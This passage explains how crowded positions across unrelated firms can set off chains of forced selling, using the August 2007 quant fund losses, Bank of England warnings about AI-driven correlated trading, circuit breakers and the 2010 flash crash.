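Combining accounts doesn't help if the positions belong to unrelated firms. Suppose ten such firms each have a $50 million cap and hold $40 million of the same shares. None has breached its limit, and no rule requires anyone to add up the ten positions. This is *crowding*, which becomes dangerous when many firms have to sell at once.

Suppose each sale of $40 million lowers the price by 2 percentage points. One firm sells because a client wants its money back. The other nine have to sell when their losses reach 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 18%. Each sale triggers the next, until the price has fallen by 20% without any bad news about the shares. The loss limits that protect each firm also spread the selling, and tighter limits would start it sooner.

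Something like this probably happened in August 2007, when several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares lost heavily within a few days. The losses were hardly visible in the wider US market, and the S&P 500 ended the week of August 6 higher than it began. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo couldn't see the funds' positions, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they ran a simple strategy of the same general kind on historical prices. It bought shares that had recently done worse than average and sold short those that had done better.

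The strategy lost 6.85% from August 7 to 9, then gained 5.92% on August 10. A fund holding $4 long and $4 short for each dollar of its capital would have lost about 27% over the three days. Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund sold its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash, which caused losses at funds with similar holdings and made them sell too. The rapid rebound fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies. A fund that obeyed its loss limit and sold on August 9 missed most of the recovery. The evidence for forced selling is indirect because it comes from prices and a simulated strategy instead of the funds' own trades.

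AI could make crowding more likely if many firms use the same few models or train on the same data. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using AI might take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a related speech in June 2026. The Bank has also been working on simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. In a simulation, researchers can change how many firms share a model while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible in a real market. The main weakness is that the results depend on how the simulated traders respond to falling prices.

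### Stopping the whole market

A kill switch at one firm can't stop other firms from selling. A market-wide one could stop every algorithm, but it would remove buyers as well as sellers. Suppose that at the current price, algorithms want to sell $200 million of shares and buy $220 million, while people want to sell $100 million and buy $40 million. Selling exceeds buying by $40 million. Switching off the algorithms removes two-thirds of the selling, but the gap grows to $60 million and the price falls further.

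Exchanges more often use a *circuit breaker*, which pauses all trading by people and algorithms. In the US, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 normally stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the day. A pause gives firms time to check their positions and look for buyers, but it prevents them from adjusting hedges, and traders who expect a pause may rush to sell first. China introduced a breaker in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Regulators suspended the breaker after it closed the market on two of its first four days.

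In the US "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, a short pause for everyone trading the main stock-index futures contract seems to have helped, while separate withdrawals by traders in individual shares made prices worse. According to the joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, buy orders for the futures contract had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level by the time the exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, then began to recover. In individual shares, however, many automated traders had withdrawn separately, partly because their own safety checks had stopped them. With so few buyers and sellers left, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had been trading minutes earlier.

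A more selective switch would stop only the algorithms causing the problem. This is possible if they all belong to one firm, because European order records include a code for the algorithm behind each order. But each firm assigns its own codes, so if ten firms ran copies of one vendor's model, the records would show ten different algorithms. A regulator would need a separate list of which firms use which model to stop only those ten.
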